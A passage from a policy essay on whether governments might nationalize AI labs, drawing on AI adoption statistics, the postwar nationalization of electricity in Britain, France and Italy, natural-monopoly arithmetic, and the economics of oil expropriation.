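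The third case is computing. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding argues that Japan failed to do so because American firms used computers more widely and had far more software engineers. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that the United States gained more productivity from computers than its industrial rivals did, partly because its universities adapted better to the demand for computing skills.

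Japan is the best of the three cases, because it had the industries that, on the older theory, should have made it dominant. But Japan also had a huge property and stock-market crash around 1990, and its population was ageing. In the second case, the United States had an enormous home market and plenty of raw materials. With only three revolutions to study, it's hard to separate the effects of these factors from the effect of skills.

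None of the cases compares a seized industry with a private one, either. They support the claim that most of the gains come from use, but are much weaker evidence on whether seizure would reduce use. The theory even gives a government some reason to worry less about seizing its labs. If a monopoly of the leading industry matters less than people think, then some damage to that industry also matters less, as long as firms can still buy good AI from it.

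AGI might also weaken Ding's theory by doing the work of the engineers his theory relies on. A small company that can't hire a software team could ask the AI to redesign its systems. Writing before this was realistic, Ding concluded that the United States was better placed than China because it was more likely to spread its AI specialists throughout its economy.

### How far AI had spread by 2026

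The United States has the best models, but it doesn't have the highest rate of AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period.

| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% |
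| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Germany | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% |

Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* ranks the United States first in AI innovation and 21st in adoption. The Chinese figure may be too low because Microsoft estimates adoption from activity on its own platforms. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that these estimates are less certain for parts of China, Russia and Iran. Microsoft also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

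Figures for firms vary much more, mainly because surveys ask different questions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in the period ending 3 May, 19.8 per cent of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks. Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, found that 55.9 per cent of the firms in its sample paid for AI in September. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the Census figure represents all American businesses, while Ramp's covers only its own customers and misses free tools. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, gives a figure of 69 per cent.

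Britain's official survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), drew on 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April. The share of firms using AI doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 per cent (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*).

Large firms are well ahead of small ones in adopting AI. In the United States, 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use it, compared with less than 20 per cent of those with four or fewer. The OECD (2026) found that 52.0 per cent of large firms and 17.4 per cent of small ones in its member countries used AI in 2025. Because large firms employ so many people, the share of firms using AI understates how far it has spread. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data from the winter of 2025–26, reports that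 18 per cent of American firms used AI but these firms employed 32 per cent of workers.

According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 41 per cent of Americans said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. If that survey and the survey of firms cover comparable workers, at least 9 per cent of workers were using AI at firms that reported no use of it.

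Most of this use is shallow. In the Census data, 57 per cent of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. The Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a European survey in which adoption exceeded 80 per cent in the Netherlands, Finland and Austria, but only 7 per cent of firms called their use significant. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. These firms are like the factories that replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else.

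The main limit on AI's economic effect today is how firms use it. Nationalizing the developers wouldn't help with that, though it might not do much harm at first. The harm would come later, if the state's products were worse, more expensive or harder to get.

### American and Chinese policies for adoption

Both governments have made adoption an official aim. America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, describes slow adoption as a bottleneck, especially in large, established organisations. It recommends places where companies can test AI under lighter rules, more training for workers, and support for open-weight models. An executive order issued the same day created a programme to export American AI. Groups of companies assemble packages of chips, data systems, models and applications for foreign buyers, and federal agencies help with financing and diplomacy. The White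 House hopes other countries will build their economies on American technology and keep buying it.

This is in tension with the effort to keep AI from China. The more widely American companies sell, the harder it is to know who uses their products, and the licensing rule of November 2026 made it harder to sell chips in several countries that might otherwise be good customers. But the programme does rely on private companies to do the exporting.

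In its "AI Plus" policy, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include phones, cars and household appliances, so people replacing their phones could take China a long way towards the targets. The measures behind the targets are quite close to what Ding would recommend. They include AI education at every level, national sites for testing applications, cheap computing power that is open to everyone, and more tolerance of failed trials. The State Council also encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work. A later policy for factories, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

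The Chinese government could take over its AI companies more easily than the American government could, yet its economic plan depends on getting many firms to use AI. The plan combines private adoption with state investment, government purchasing and official targets, which suggests that a state can push adoption hard without commanding the developers. However, a published economic policy wouldn't reveal what China plans for military AI.

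### What state command could damage

If the American government merged the leading labs into one project run by the Defense Department, firms that use AI would lose their choice of supplier. A hospital that dislikes one developer's prices or rules can now switch to another, and each developer has to guess what hospitals will want next. Adam Thierer makes this his main objection in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Thierer calls markets a process of discovery, in which many firms try things and most ideas fail. If the state co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop.

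The risk of seizure could reduce investment even before the government seized anything. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and would be worth $11.5 billion to a private owner. If the government might take it and pay only $7 billion, investors who put the chance of seizure above one in three would expect to lose money. A promise of full compensation would solve this if investors believed it, but a government tempted to buy control at a discount would find it hard to convince them.

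State control would affect talent partly through pay and freedom, since many researchers could work elsewhere. It would also affect how people move between companies, which is one way skills spread. The programmers who left the SAGE air defence project took what they had learned to other businesses. A secure site that researchers can't easily leave would protect secrets from China, but it would also stop the researchers' knowledge from reaching American banks and manufacturers.

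Companies give AI systems sensitive data such as contracts, source code and medical records, and they may trust a private developer with it more than the state. A bank might hesitate to send such data to a model run by the Defense Department, and a newspaper or a law firm suing the government would probably refuse. The government can force private developers to hand over data, but usually through a legal process that the developers can contest.

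Foreign customers would have an even stronger reason to hesitate. A German manufacturer that already worries about depending on an American company would worry more about depending on the American military, which could cut off the service in a trade dispute. Cheap Chinese open-weight models, which the manufacturer can run on its own computers, would look safer. Lost sales abroad would leave less money for the next model and make the export programme much harder to sustain.

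Weaker forms of control would do less of this damage, and Thierer's argument is weakest against them. He rejects "soft" nationalization, meaning shareholdings and profit-sharing deals, along with "hard" government ownership, because both assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. His targets include Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal that the government own half of the big AI companies, and reported talks between Trump administration officials and developers about buying shares or sharing profits. Owning half of a company could let officials choose what it builds, unlike the 5 per cent stake that Altman reportedly floated. Thierer would accept broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, and a small passive shareholding is more like a tax than like government control of the company.

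### How state-owned firms have performed

The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government shareholdings in technology companies have a consistently troubled record. The broader evidence is more mixed. Boardman and Vining (1989), in *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments*, compared the 500 largest industrial firms outside the United States and found that state-owned and partly state-owned firms were less profitable and less productive than similar private ones. Caves and Christensen (1980), in *The Relative Efficiency of Public and Private Firms in a Competitive Environment*, studied Canada's two big railways, one public and one private. They found no sign that the public one was less efficient, which they attributed to competition between the two.

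Railways don't change as fast as AI, and there are few careful comparisons from industries that do. Individual cases are mixed. France nationalised the computer maker Bull in 1982 and spent years covering its losses. Taiwan's government put up nearly half the money to found the chipmaker TSMC in 1987, which now makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC had an experienced manager from the American chip industry, private shareholders, and customers around the world who could have gone elsewhere.

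A government that seized an AI lab for military reasons would probably put military uses ahead of civilian ones, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it put weapons ahead of civilian electricity. An op-ed summarised by OODA Loop argues that electricity might have become almost free if the Commission had set different priorities. That is hard to believe, because nuclear plants are very expensive to build whoever runs them.

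The evidence suggests that who owns a firm matters less than whether it has competitors and customers it could lose. This is a strong argument against merging the labs, but a weaker one against the state owning one of several.

### Private ownership without wide adoption

The case for leaving labs in private hands depends on the labs selling their best systems, which they may not do. Anthropic considered its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, for safety reasons, but a lab could also hold back a model to make money. If an AI can design better drugs or chips than anyone else, its owner might earn more by selling the drugs and chips than by renting the AI to competitors. Other firms could then buy the finished products but couldn't rebuild their own work around the AI.

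While several labs are within months of each other, competition discourages each from holding back a model, because it would lose customers to its rivals. If one lab got far ahead, perhaps by automating its research, that pressure would disappear. A government could then require the lab, as a condition of its licence, to give other firms access, though it would have to weigh this against the danger of letting more people use the model.

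A few large users might also capture most of the gains. ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens* reports that AI adoption among small firms in OECD countries rose from 7 to 17.5 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while adoption among large firms rose from 30.4 to 52.1 per cent, widening the gap by 11 percentage points. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found a similar pattern for AI agents. Forty per cent of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

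AI use grew proportionally faster among small firms than large ones between 2023 and 2025. Large firms were about 4.3 times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023, and three times as likely in 2025. If large firms get most of the gains, that matters more for fairness than for national power. A country whose biggest companies become twice as productive is much stronger, even if its small firms haven't changed, and it can tax the profits.

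The hardest reply to answer is that a government could own a lab and still sell its services to everyone. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning both companies into government agencies that provide AI as a public good. It would separate developing new products from running the computers, and manage development much like the national laboratories. Supporters of public AI at Vanderbilt University add that the federal government has driven much innovation before, which the early history of computing confirms.

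Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, objects that a public utility such as a water company has customers who can't go anywhere else, while AI companies compete with foreign rivals who may move faster. A public AI agency would therefore probably lose customers if it became slow. But like Canada's public railway, it would have a competitor, which might keep it efficient.

The effect on adoption would depend largely on why the government had taken the lab. An agency with a legal duty to serve every customer on equal terms might do little harm to adoption, and might reach small firms that private developers ignore. A project set up to win a war would have to keep its best model secret, and in a crisis it would take computing power away from its customers.

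## Why electricity was nationalized although the whole economy used it

Nearly every business and household uses electricity, and private firms found most of its uses. Yet Britain, France and Italy nationalized the companies that supplied it, mainly for economic reasons. Anyone who expects AI labs to stay private because AGI's value is mostly economic has to explain why these electricity companies did not.

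### Why one supplier can be cheaper than two

A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more. Suppose that a town's electricity network costs 100 a year to build and maintain, however much electricity it carries, and that each unit of electricity costs another 1. If a company sells q units, then:

average cost = 100/q + 1

One company selling 100 units spends 200, or 2 per unit. If two companies each build a network and sell 50 units, each spends 150, or 3 per unit. Together they spend 300 to supply the same amount of electricity, because the town is now paying for two sets of cables.

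But the single company can charge almost 3, because a rival that took half the market at that price would lose money. If the government makes the company charge 1, the cost of an extra unit, the company loses 100 a year. So the government can set a price of about 2, or own the company and charge that price itself. The economic historians James Foreman-Peck and Robert Millward attribute public ownership largely to the difficulty of funding and regulating such industries, according to Times Higher Education's *All for a good lost clause*.

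A second supplier is less wasteful in a bigger market. If customers buy 1,000 units, one company supplying them all has an average cost of 1.1, while two companies selling 500 each have an average cost of 1.2. The second network therefore raises costs by 9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the smaller market.

Gilbert and Kahn call the high-voltage grid and local distribution lines classic natural monopolies. Power stations fit the description less well, because several competing stations can feed the same grid.

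### Britain

Much of Britain's electricity industry was public long before 1947. Emanuel Shinwell, the minister of fuel and power, described the industry's history to Parliament in a speech recorded in Hansard's *Electricity Bill*. The first electricity Act, in 1882, treated supply as a job for local councils. Private companies could get a franchise, but the council could buy them out after 21 years, a period Parliament extended to 42 years in 1888.

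This produced many small suppliers. In 1919 the government proposed regional boards with the power to force them to merge, but dropped that power after strong opposition in the House of Lords. Voluntary mergers then failed. In 1926 a Conservative government set up the Central Electricity Board, a public body that built a national grid to connect the power stations, but local distribution stayed as it was.

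In 1947 there were still 563 suppliers, and councils owned 362 of them. Some provided alternating current and others direct current, at many different voltages. People on opposite sides of a street sometimes paid different kinds of charges. Councils' old rights to buy local suppliers threatened to break up the industry further. Bournemouth's council, for example, wanted to buy the part of its local company that made 85 per cent of the sales, which would have left the company with the surrounding countryside.

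The Bill gave power stations to one national authority and local distribution to 14 area boards. Shinwell wanted standard voltages and charges, lower profits and more electricity in rural areas. He planned to spend about £400 million on distribution, much of it in the countryside, and at least £200 million on power stations.

R. S. Hudson, who opened the debate for the opposition, agreed that distribution needed reform but doubted that public ownership would protect customers. He knew of six court cases about suppliers favouring some customers over others. The one private company had won its case, while four of the five councils had lost theirs. Six cases aren't many, but a public AI agency could favour some customers too.

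Support for public ownership went well beyond the Labour Party. In 1943, Winston Churchill spoke of a "broadening field for State ownership", especially of monopolies (quoted by the Lord Chancellor in Hansard, 1947). *The Political Economy of Nationalisation in Britain, 1920–1950* (Millward and Singleton, 1995) explains how many moderate and well-informed groups came to believe that public ownership would help the economy.

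Shinwell gave no military reason for the Bill. However, Coleman argues in *Security of Supply* (2019) that energy security had been central to British electricity policy since the First World War, partly because better power stations and networks could produce the same power from less coal. Energy security is a strategic motive, but a government can have the same concern about any essential input, including food.

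### France

France nationalized electricity during a severe shortage. In late 1945, Paris had no power from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m., except for about an hour at lunchtime, according to Fondation Gabriel Péri's *Marcel Paul* (2022). France had already been falling behind before the war, as its electricity output doubled between 1925 and 1939 while world output tripled.

About 200 French companies generated electricity, another 100 transmitted it and 1,150 distributed it, according to Brass's *Electricité de France*. In the Lyon region, two companies competed to supply the same place, one with alternating current from a dam and the other with direct current from a coal-fired station. On 8 April 1946 the National Assembly voted almost unanimously to nationalize the industry, and most of it went to a new state company, Électricité de France (EDF).

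The main motive was industrial growth. Defeat by Germany had exposed the weakness of a still largely rural economy, and the government thought a single company could expand supply fastest. The choice of a public company owed a lot to Marcel Paul, the Communist minister for industrial production. The French left hated the electricity companies' owners, who had often funded right-wing groups, and many people suspected them of collaborating with the Germans. Later that year a new constitution, quoted in a report for the Assemblée nationale, declared that national public services and de facto monopolies must become public property.

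The war mattered a great deal, but mostly because it had discredited the owners and shown that France needed more industry. France's civil nuclear programme had close ties to its nuclear weapons, but the programme began after nationalization.

EDF, the state monopoly, could build very quickly. Its *L'énergie des Français depuis 80 ans* reports that it built 60 dams in less than ten years. Nuclear power then rose from 8 per cent of EDF's output in 1973 to 75 per cent in 1990. But EDF could also make very large mistakes. It overestimated demand, and by 1988 its reactors were running at an average of only 61 per cent of capacity, compared with 74 per cent in West Germany. To use some of the surplus, EDF agreed to sell electricity to the aluminium producer Pechiney at half what it cost to generate.

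### Italy

Italy nationalized electricity in December 1962, during an economic boom. Public bodies already provided about 30 per cent of supply, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ente Nazionale per L'energia Elettrica*. The new state company, ENEL, eventually absorbed 1,189 other companies.

Renato Giannetti, writing in l'Unità (2002), gives two motives for nationalizing Italy's electricity. Critics thought that private monopolies kept prices up and had little reason to expand, and economists of the time believed that growth depended heavily on the supply of energy. The bill, the Senato della Repubblica's *Istituzione dell'Ente nazionale per l'energia elettrica* (1962), required ENEL to provide enough electricity for balanced economic development at the lowest running cost, and it gave no military purpose.

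Nencioni (1962), who opposed the Bill, considered these official reasons a cover for a deal with the Socialist Party, whose votes the government needed. His *Relazione di minoranza della Commissione Speciale* pointed out that the network already reached every settlement of more than 200 people, and that power stations under construction would leave Italy with about 18 per cent more electricity than it needed by the end of 1964. These figures are good evidence that there was no urgent shortage. But the Socialist document he quotes as proof also gives an economic reason, that industrialization required public control of energy.

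Regulation had also failed. The government formally controlled electricity prices, but the private companies didn't fully disclose what they charged their largest industrial customers, so officials often lacked the information they needed. The companies also paid political parties and newspapers to support them.

### What the owners received

Amigoni (1962), in *Relazione della Commissione Speciale*, compared the terms in all three countries for the Italian Senate.

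| Country | Price of listed companies | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| France | Average share price, September 1944 to April 1945 | 3% bonds, repaid over 50 years or more |
| Britain | Average share price during certain periods of 1945 and 1946 | 3% bonds, repaid after 20 to 25 years |
| Italy | Average share price, 1959 to 1961 | Cash over ten years, with 5.5% interest |

British councils got much worse terms than shareholders. The new boards took over the debts on the councils' electricity businesses but paid the councils nothing for what customers had already paid off. Shinwell argued that paying the councils for it would make those customers pay twice.

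Italy paid the compensation to the electricity companies themselves and let them stay in business, hoping that they would build a modern chemical industry. Railway companies had similarly used their compensation to develop electricity after 1905. This time the plan mostly failed, and Guido Carli, the central bank governor who had supported it, later blamed a lack of real entrepreneurs. ENEL had to borrow to pay the compensation, which came to 2.3 trillion lire including interest.

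These formulas suited companies whose value changed fairly slowly. Suppose an AI company is worth 100 in one year, 300 in the next and 900 in the third. A three-year average would pay its owners 433, less than half of its latest value. American courts would probably not accept that as "just compensation", so a government that nationalized an AI lab would have to pay much closer to the latest value.

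### The American alternative

The United States left most of its electricity industry in private hands and regulated it. From 1907, starting with New York and Wisconsin, states set up commissions to supervise electricity companies. A company usually got a local monopoly, and in return had to serve everyone in its area at prices the commission approved. The commission added up the company's running costs and a fair return on its investment, then set prices to cover the total. In the earlier example, this method would give a price of about 2. Stern (2017) finds that governments have consistently used this kind of economic regulation for network industries, from railways to telecommunications.

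Cost-based prices give companies a reason to exaggerate their costs. By 1932 eight holding companies, whose main business was owning other companies, controlled nearly three-quarters of America's private electricity industry. A holding company could sell equipment or advice to its own utilities at inflated prices, which the utilities' customers then paid. Shinwell suspected British holding companies of doing the same. A state commission could do little about a group that operated in many states, so in 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which made these groups register with a federal agency and limited most of them to a single connected electricity system.

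Regulation had also failed to bring electricity to the countryside. According to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026), only about 10 per cent of rural Americans had it in the 1930s, because private companies didn't expect to make money there. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and sold power. From 1935 the Rural Electrification Administration lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines. Private companies sued the TVA repeatedly and put up "spite lines", whose only purpose was to stop cooperatives from forming. By the mid-1950s more than 90 per cent of American farms had electricity.

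Defence was a more explicit motive for the TVA than for the European takeovers. The Act that created the TVA lists national defence among its purposes, and the TVA took over a dam and factories that the government had begun in the First World War to make explosives. In the Second World War it supplied power for enriching uranium. But the TVA covers only one region, and private companies still serve roughly seven in ten American electricity customers.

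In 1918, during the First World War, President Wilson put the country's private telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office, but he returned them to their owners a year later. A government can therefore seize a whole network for military reasons without keeping it.

Weak regulation may help explain why some countries nationalized electricity. Shinwell complained that British companies had been almost free of financial control, and Italian officials couldn't even find out the prices. But France and Britain were also recovering from a war and had strong left-wing parties, so comparing countries can't isolate the effect of regulation.

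Ownership at least lets the state see the company's accounts. *Regulation Of The Electric Supply Industry In Italy* says that Italy didn't need a complex regulatory system while ENEL had nearly the whole market. But politicians used ENEL for other purposes, holding down its prices to fight inflation and keeping it from cutting staff. Its workforce grew from about 68,000 in 1963 to nearly 118,000 in 1981. British ministers and managers had a similar problem. Woodhouse (2026), in *Power Failure*, says people were still arguing in the 1960s over whether nationalized industries were independent businesses or tools of government policy.

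### State supply and private use

State ownership doesn't seem to have slowed the spread of electricity much. Nencioni mentions a rule of thumb that demand doubles every ten years. In Italy, output rose from 24.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 1950 to 56.2 billion in 1960, when most of the industry was private. In France, consumption doubled between 1960 and 1970 under the state-owned EDF. This is only a rough comparison, since both countries were growing quickly.

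One reason is that the state took the supply networks and left most manufacturers alone. Private firms went on making motors, lamps and washing machines, and customers decided what to use them for. Britain's Bill let the new authority make electrical equipment, and the boards could sell appliances, but it didn't nationalize existing manufacturers. Italy protected private business further by barring ENEL from owning other Italian companies. It also let factories keep their own power stations if they used more than 70 per cent of the output themselves.

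In an AI equivalent, the state would own the supply of general models while private firms built products with them. This weakens the argument that nationalizing the labs would necessarily slow adoption. But electricity is a standard product. Once a country has settled on a voltage, a kilowatt-hour from a state company is as useful as one from a private company, whereas a state lab's model might soon be worse than its competitors'.

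### Is AI a natural monopoly?

AI has one important feature of a natural monopoly, which is that training a frontier model costs a great deal however many people use it. If two labs train similar models, each pays that cost, so with the same numbers as before, their average cost would be 3 instead of 2.

But that calculation assumes that competition changes nothing else. If competition led both labs to train their models for 50 instead of 100, their average cost would fall to 2, the same as the monopoly's. A lab that follows another may also avoid most of the fixed cost. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used an estimated eleventh of GPT-5's computing power. If its whole fixed cost were also an eleventh of 100, its average cost on 50 units would be about 1.2. The real saving is probably smaller, because computing power is only part of the cost, but a second electricity network could not save money this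 way by copying the first.

Customers can also change AI suppliers much more easily than electricity suppliers. A house usually has one electricity line, while a programmer can send one question to Claude and the next to Gemini. Switching gets harder when a company has connected a model to its own data and software, but it doesn't require new cables. Most of the old reason for state supply in rural areas also disappears, because a farm with an internet connection can use the same AI as a bank in New York.

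These conditions might not last. If training costs grew tenfold, to 1,000, while the market grew only from 100 units to 200, the average cost per unit would be 6 with one lab serving the market and 11 with two labs splitting it equally. A lab that automated its research might also build a model so much better that nobody wanted its rivals' models, which would give it a monopoly even if two labs could serve the market cheaply.

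Britain, France and Italy also nationalized electricity after its basic technology was settled, so the new state companies knew roughly what they had to build. Britain did so 65 years after its first electricity law, and France and Italy more than 60 years after their first networks appeared. Developers replace AI models within months, so a government that took over a lab today would also have to invent the next model.

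Price regulation would also have trouble keeping up. A commission can set a price for a kilowatt-hour, but an hour of an AI agent's work may be worth far more in 2027 than in 2026. Costs would be hard to check because some labs buy computing power from their own investors, much as American utilities once bought services from their holding companies. A duty to serve customers on equal terms would be easier to enforce and address the fear that a lab might keep its best model for itself.

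Data centres resemble the old electricity industry more closely. They cost billions of dollars, take up a lot of land and depend on the local grid. But a customer in Ohio can use a data centre in Texas, so data centres can compete much as power stations on a shared grid do.

The clearest natural monopoly in AI is the grid that powers the data centres, and governments already own or regulate it. Gioino cites a Carnegie Mellon estimate that data centres could raise average American electricity bills by 8 per cent by 2030. Regulators could reduce that increase by making data centres pay for the power lines and power stations they need, without taking over an AI company.

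## Oil, rents and the economic motive for taking over AI companies

A government might take over AI companies just for their profits, whether or not AGI helps win wars. Many governments have taken over oil companies for this reason. They wanted the rent, which is the profit above what it takes to keep a firm or resource in use. If a barrel sells for $70 and costs $10 to produce, including a normal return for investors, it earns a rent of $60. In principle, a government can take the whole $60 and the company will still find it worthwhile to produce the oil.

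### Why investors lose their bargaining power

Suppose an oilfield costs 1,000 to develop. It then brings in 120 a year and costs 20 a year to run, which leaves 100. Investors who want a 7 per cent return need 70 of that, so the government can tax away at most 30. If it asks for more, the company will drill somewhere else.

Once the company has built the wells and pipelines, it can't take them away or get its 1,000 back. It will keep producing as long as it covers its running costs, so the government can now demand nearly all of the 100. The economist Raymond Vernon described this loss of leverage, known as the "obsolescing bargain", in 1971. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls it the best-known model of how multinational companies and host governments deal with each other.

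### When governments seized oil companies

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin's *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011) studies nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. An earlier version, which they summarized for VoxEU, counted 73 between 1960 and 2002. Most came in the 1970s, when oil was very expensive. They almost stopped after prices fell in the 1980s and started again when prices rose in the 2000s.

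Governments were also more likely to seize oil companies when their countries were less democratic or their leaders faced fewer checks. Both patterns held when the economists compared each country only with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries can't explain them.

A government could collect more money when oil prices rise by linking taxes to the price. This would leave the company in charge, and private companies usually run oilfields better than governments do. But as Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin explain in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, the government can't commit to leaving the company in private hands, and the company can't commit to paying high taxes. The company's main protection is that the government wants revenue from future investment. When prices are unusually high, the money available now may be worth more to the government than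 that future revenue.

A government can also gain control of a project without formally seizing it. In 2006 a Russian environmental agency threatened to withdraw Shell's licence for the Sakhalin-2 oilfield, and Shell then had to sell half of the project plus one share to Gazprom, the national gas monopoly.

*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry* (Mahdavi 2014) measured nationalization differently, by the creation of a national oil company. Across 65 countries from 1945 to 2005, high prices and undemocratic government again made nationalization more likely. So did recent nationalizations elsewhere, perhaps because they made retaliation less likely. It is reassuring that the two studies agree, but so many of the takeovers happened in the 1970s that it is hard to separate the effect of high prices from that of imitation.

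Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, when prices were low and its leaders faced fairly strong checks on their power for an undemocratic country. Mahdavi attributes the decision partly to an unfair division of the profits. From 1930 to 1950, Britain consistently got more from Iranian oil than Iran did. The British government owned most of the company that produced it, having bought a majority of the shares in 1914 to secure fuel for the navy. American companies and the Saudi government split profits almost equally over the same period. Saudi Arabia didn't begin to nationalize its oil until 1974 and took full ownership in 1980.

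After Iran nationalized its oil industry, a British-led boycott stopped almost all of its oil exports. In 1953 Britain and the United States backed a coup that removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and a year later a group of foreign companies took over running the industry in return for half the profits. After three years with very little oil income, Iran had roughly the deal that Saudi Arabia had got by negotiating. A comparison of two countries can't prove that unfairness causes nationalization, and Mahdavi acknowledges that the statistical evidence for this factor is weaker than for the others.

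The case also shows that a government's motive doesn't determine how it takes control. Britain bought shares for military reasons, while Iran seized the company because it wanted more of the revenue.

### When seizure pays

In the oilfield example, the government collects 30 a year in tax. Suppose that it would earn 60 a year if it seized the field without paying for it, since it would run the field less efficiently than the company. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and at a discount rate of 5 per cent, 105 next year is worth 100 now. The value today of a steady yearly income is then the income divided by 0.05:

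tax: 30 / 0.05 = 600

seizure: 60 / 0.05 = 1,200

Seizure looks twice as good. But skilled staff may leave and investors may stay away, so the income may not last. If it shrinks by 30 per cent a year, the calculation becomes:

seizure: 60 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 171

The government would have done much better to keep taxing the company. With these numbers, seizure pays only if the income shrinks at a rate below the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, even a fairly slow decline makes seizure a mistake. But a ruler who expects to lose power soon may care very little about the future, and so have a much higher discount rate. Above 30 per cent, the shrinking income is worth more than the tax, which may help explain why seizures are more common where institutions are weak.

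The calculation assumes that the company would keep investing and so keep paying 30 a year. If the field declined by 30 per cent a year no matter who owned it, the tax would be worth only 86 and seizure would again be worth twice as much.

It also leaves out compensation. The owners earn 70 a year, which is worth 1,000 to them at the 7 per cent return they require. If the government had to pay them 1,000, its own income would rise from 30 to 60, an increase worth at most 600. To profit, it would have to earn more than 80 a year from a field that yields 100 under the company. A government that has to pay a fair price therefore profits only if it runs the business nearly as well as the owners did. A government that wants a weapon might willingly pay the 1,000.

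Evidence from oil broadly supports taxing companies rather than taking them over. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that governments often earn more per barrel by taxing private companies than by owning the producer. Its main example is Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, which nearly lost money on each barrel in 2012 even though oil was expensive. But the Mexican government taxed Pemex very heavily, so the company's low profits don't mean the government got little from it.

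### Data centres, weights and researchers

Oil in the ground can't leave the country, and it keeps most of its value if nobody pumps it for a year. Most of an AI company's assets can leave or would lose much of their value if left unused for that long. The table below applies the same calculation to each kind of asset, assuming that it alone earns the state 60 a year at first. The rates of decline are rough guesses.

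| Asset | Can the owner move it? | Decline per year | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings and power connections | No | 3% | 750 |
| Chips | Yes, with some difficulty | 25% | 200 |
| Weights | Yes, by copying them | 90% | 63 |

Only the buildings and power connections are worth more than the 600 from taxation, and they earn very little without chips. The weights lose value fastest because open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within about four to eight months. Researchers aren't in the table because a government can't own them. They can resign the day after the seizure, and some could start again in another country.

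The state could keep its income up by buying new chips and training new models. If that cost half of the 60, the state would be left with 30 a year, the same as it got from the tax.

Vernon's obsolescing bargain applies less well to frontier developers than to oil companies. An oil company makes its largest investment at the start, while a frontier developer has to pay for a better model and more chips almost every year, so the government still needs its cooperation. The theory probably fits best when an American company owns a data centre in another country. The host government could seize the buildings and chips, but the owner could delete the weights remotely, and the United States could block replacement chips.

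Fully automated research would change this, because a seized lab would no longer need its staff. The state would still have to pay for chips, but the income could last much longer, which would make seizure for profit far more attractive than it is now.

AI companies currently have little profit to seize. High oil prices bring in cash that a government can take immediately, but many AI companies still lose money. Their enormous valuations reflect future rents that investors expect, which a seizure could destroy. A government that wants a share of those rents has better reason to ask for stock than to take over the company.

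### The American proposals of 2026

In February 2025 President Trump told the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, within 90 days. In June 2026 Reason (2026) reported that the administration still hadn't released any details. That month Trump said he would soon talk to AI companies about government stakes in them. He spoke of arrangements in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He didn't explain how this would work, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for it existed. According to Allison Schrager of the Manhattan Institute, Vice-President J. D. Vance had a similarly vague idea that the government might buy some shares.

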